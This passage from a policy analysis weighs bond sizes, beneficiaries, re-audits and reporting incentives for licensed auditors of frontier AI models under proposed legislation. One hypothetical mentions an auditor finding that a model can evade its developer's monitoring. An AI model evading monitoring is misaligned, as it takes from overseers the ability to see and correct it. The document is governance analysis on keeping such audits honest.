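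The threat of losing a licence could also replace part of the bond. If a licensed auditor expected to earn $600,000 a year in profit for the next five years, those profits would be worth about $2.3 million today at a 10 percent discount rate. The bond would then need to be only about $2 million.

If redoing the audit would cost only $2 million, the penalty rule means a legislature would probably have to set the $4.3 million forfeit. The money would do little for victims. The FRONTIER Act counts property damage as catastrophic only above $1 billion, and the bond would cover about 0.4 percent of that.

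The re-audit may not require a new legal power, because the bill would already let the government order a further assessment to reproduce an auditor's findings. To deter cheating, officials would have to order these assessments at random as well as after an accident, and pay for them. If each re-audit cost $300,000, re-auditing every $2 million audit would add 15 percent to the cost.

### Who should be able to claim

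A developer that could claim on a $4.3 million bond would have more power over its auditor than one that merely paid the $2 million fee. Suppose the auditor plans to report that a model can evade the developer's monitoring. The developer replies that the auditor ran the tests badly, and threatens to claim. If the auditor expects to spend $300,000 on lawyers and thinks it has a 20 percent chance of losing, the threat is worth

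$300,000 + 0.2 × $4.3 million = $1.16 million

New York's bill would stop a developer from making the auditor's pay depend on the audit's findings, and the FRONTIER Act has a similar rule for yearly compliance audits. A developer that held a bond from the auditor could still pay the full fee and then take twice that amount from the bond in what looked like a dispute about quality. The auditor could avoid this by describing a serious finding as minor.

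A regulator would be a better beneficiary, since it has no model to sell and the FRONTIER Act would let it read the unredacted evidence. But it would have its own biases. A government that wanted its country's AI companies to succeed might go easy on an auditor that overlooked problems. After a disaster, officials might be eager to blame the auditor they had licensed.

If developers had to buy insurance, their insurers would also be reasonable beneficiaries. An insurer wants to hear about a dangerous flaw before it agrees to cover the model, so it has little reason to punish an auditor for reporting one. After paying a large claim, however, the insurer would want its money back and might search the auditor's logs for any missing entry.

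People harmed by a model have the strongest moral claim to the money, but they could come forward only after the harm had occurred, and they would have to show that the skipped test would have prevented it. If 50 families shared $4.3 million, each would receive $86,000. A victims' fund that received all forfeited money could avoid the question of causation, because the auditor would owe the money for breaking its duty, whether or not anyone had been harmed yet.

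Whoever receives the money should not also decide whether the auditor has failed. A regulator or insurer could request a re-audit, and an independent panel could choose the second auditor at random and rule on the result. The developer could give evidence but could not start a claim. The panel would need to watch for rivalry between the auditors, because there are so few of them that the second may want the first one's clients.

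### Small auditors and cautious reports

An auditor working on four audits at once would need about $17 million in bonds. By the construction industry's rule of thumb, it would need roughly $0.9 million to $1.7 million of working capital to get them. Even a consistently honest auditor that finished four audits a year would have an 18 percent chance of failing at least one re-audit within five years. A large accounting firm could treat the loss as a cost of doing business, but a nonprofit with 20 staff might have to close.

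Langenbucher points out that established firms have a reputation to protect but may also sell consulting to the companies they audit, so large firms are not always safer. New specialists often lack that conflict of interest, but they have less reputation to lose and may try to win clients by being lenient.

Subcontracting could keep some specialists in the market. The FRONTIER Act would let a licensed auditor hire other organisations for parts of an assessment while remaining responsible for all of it. A ten-person team good at testing for cyberattacks could work under a larger firm's bond. The larger firm would probably ask the team to share any loss, but it could judge the team's work better than a surety could.

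Penalties also affect what auditors write. Under the bill, an auditor would lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate solution that the developer ignored. The auditor's safest course would be to list every weakness it could think of. A report with 60 warnings would protect the auditor, but the developer might overlook the one that mattered. A bond that covered only specified steps would create less pressure to over-report, because adding warnings would not help the auditor keep its money.

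A large bond could also discourage an auditor from admitting its own mistakes. The bill would give an auditor seven days to report that new information had made an earlier finding invalid. Suppose an auditor realises it accidentally left out a test. It would lose $4.3 million by admitting this, but only about $640,000 on average by saying nothing, if the chance of being caught is perhaps 15 percent. An auditor should therefore forfeit much less for a mistake it reports itself, perhaps only the cost of running the missing test. This reduction should apply only if the auditor reports the mistake before it knows about a re-audit. Otherwise a dishonest auditor could skip tests and confess only when someone was about to check.
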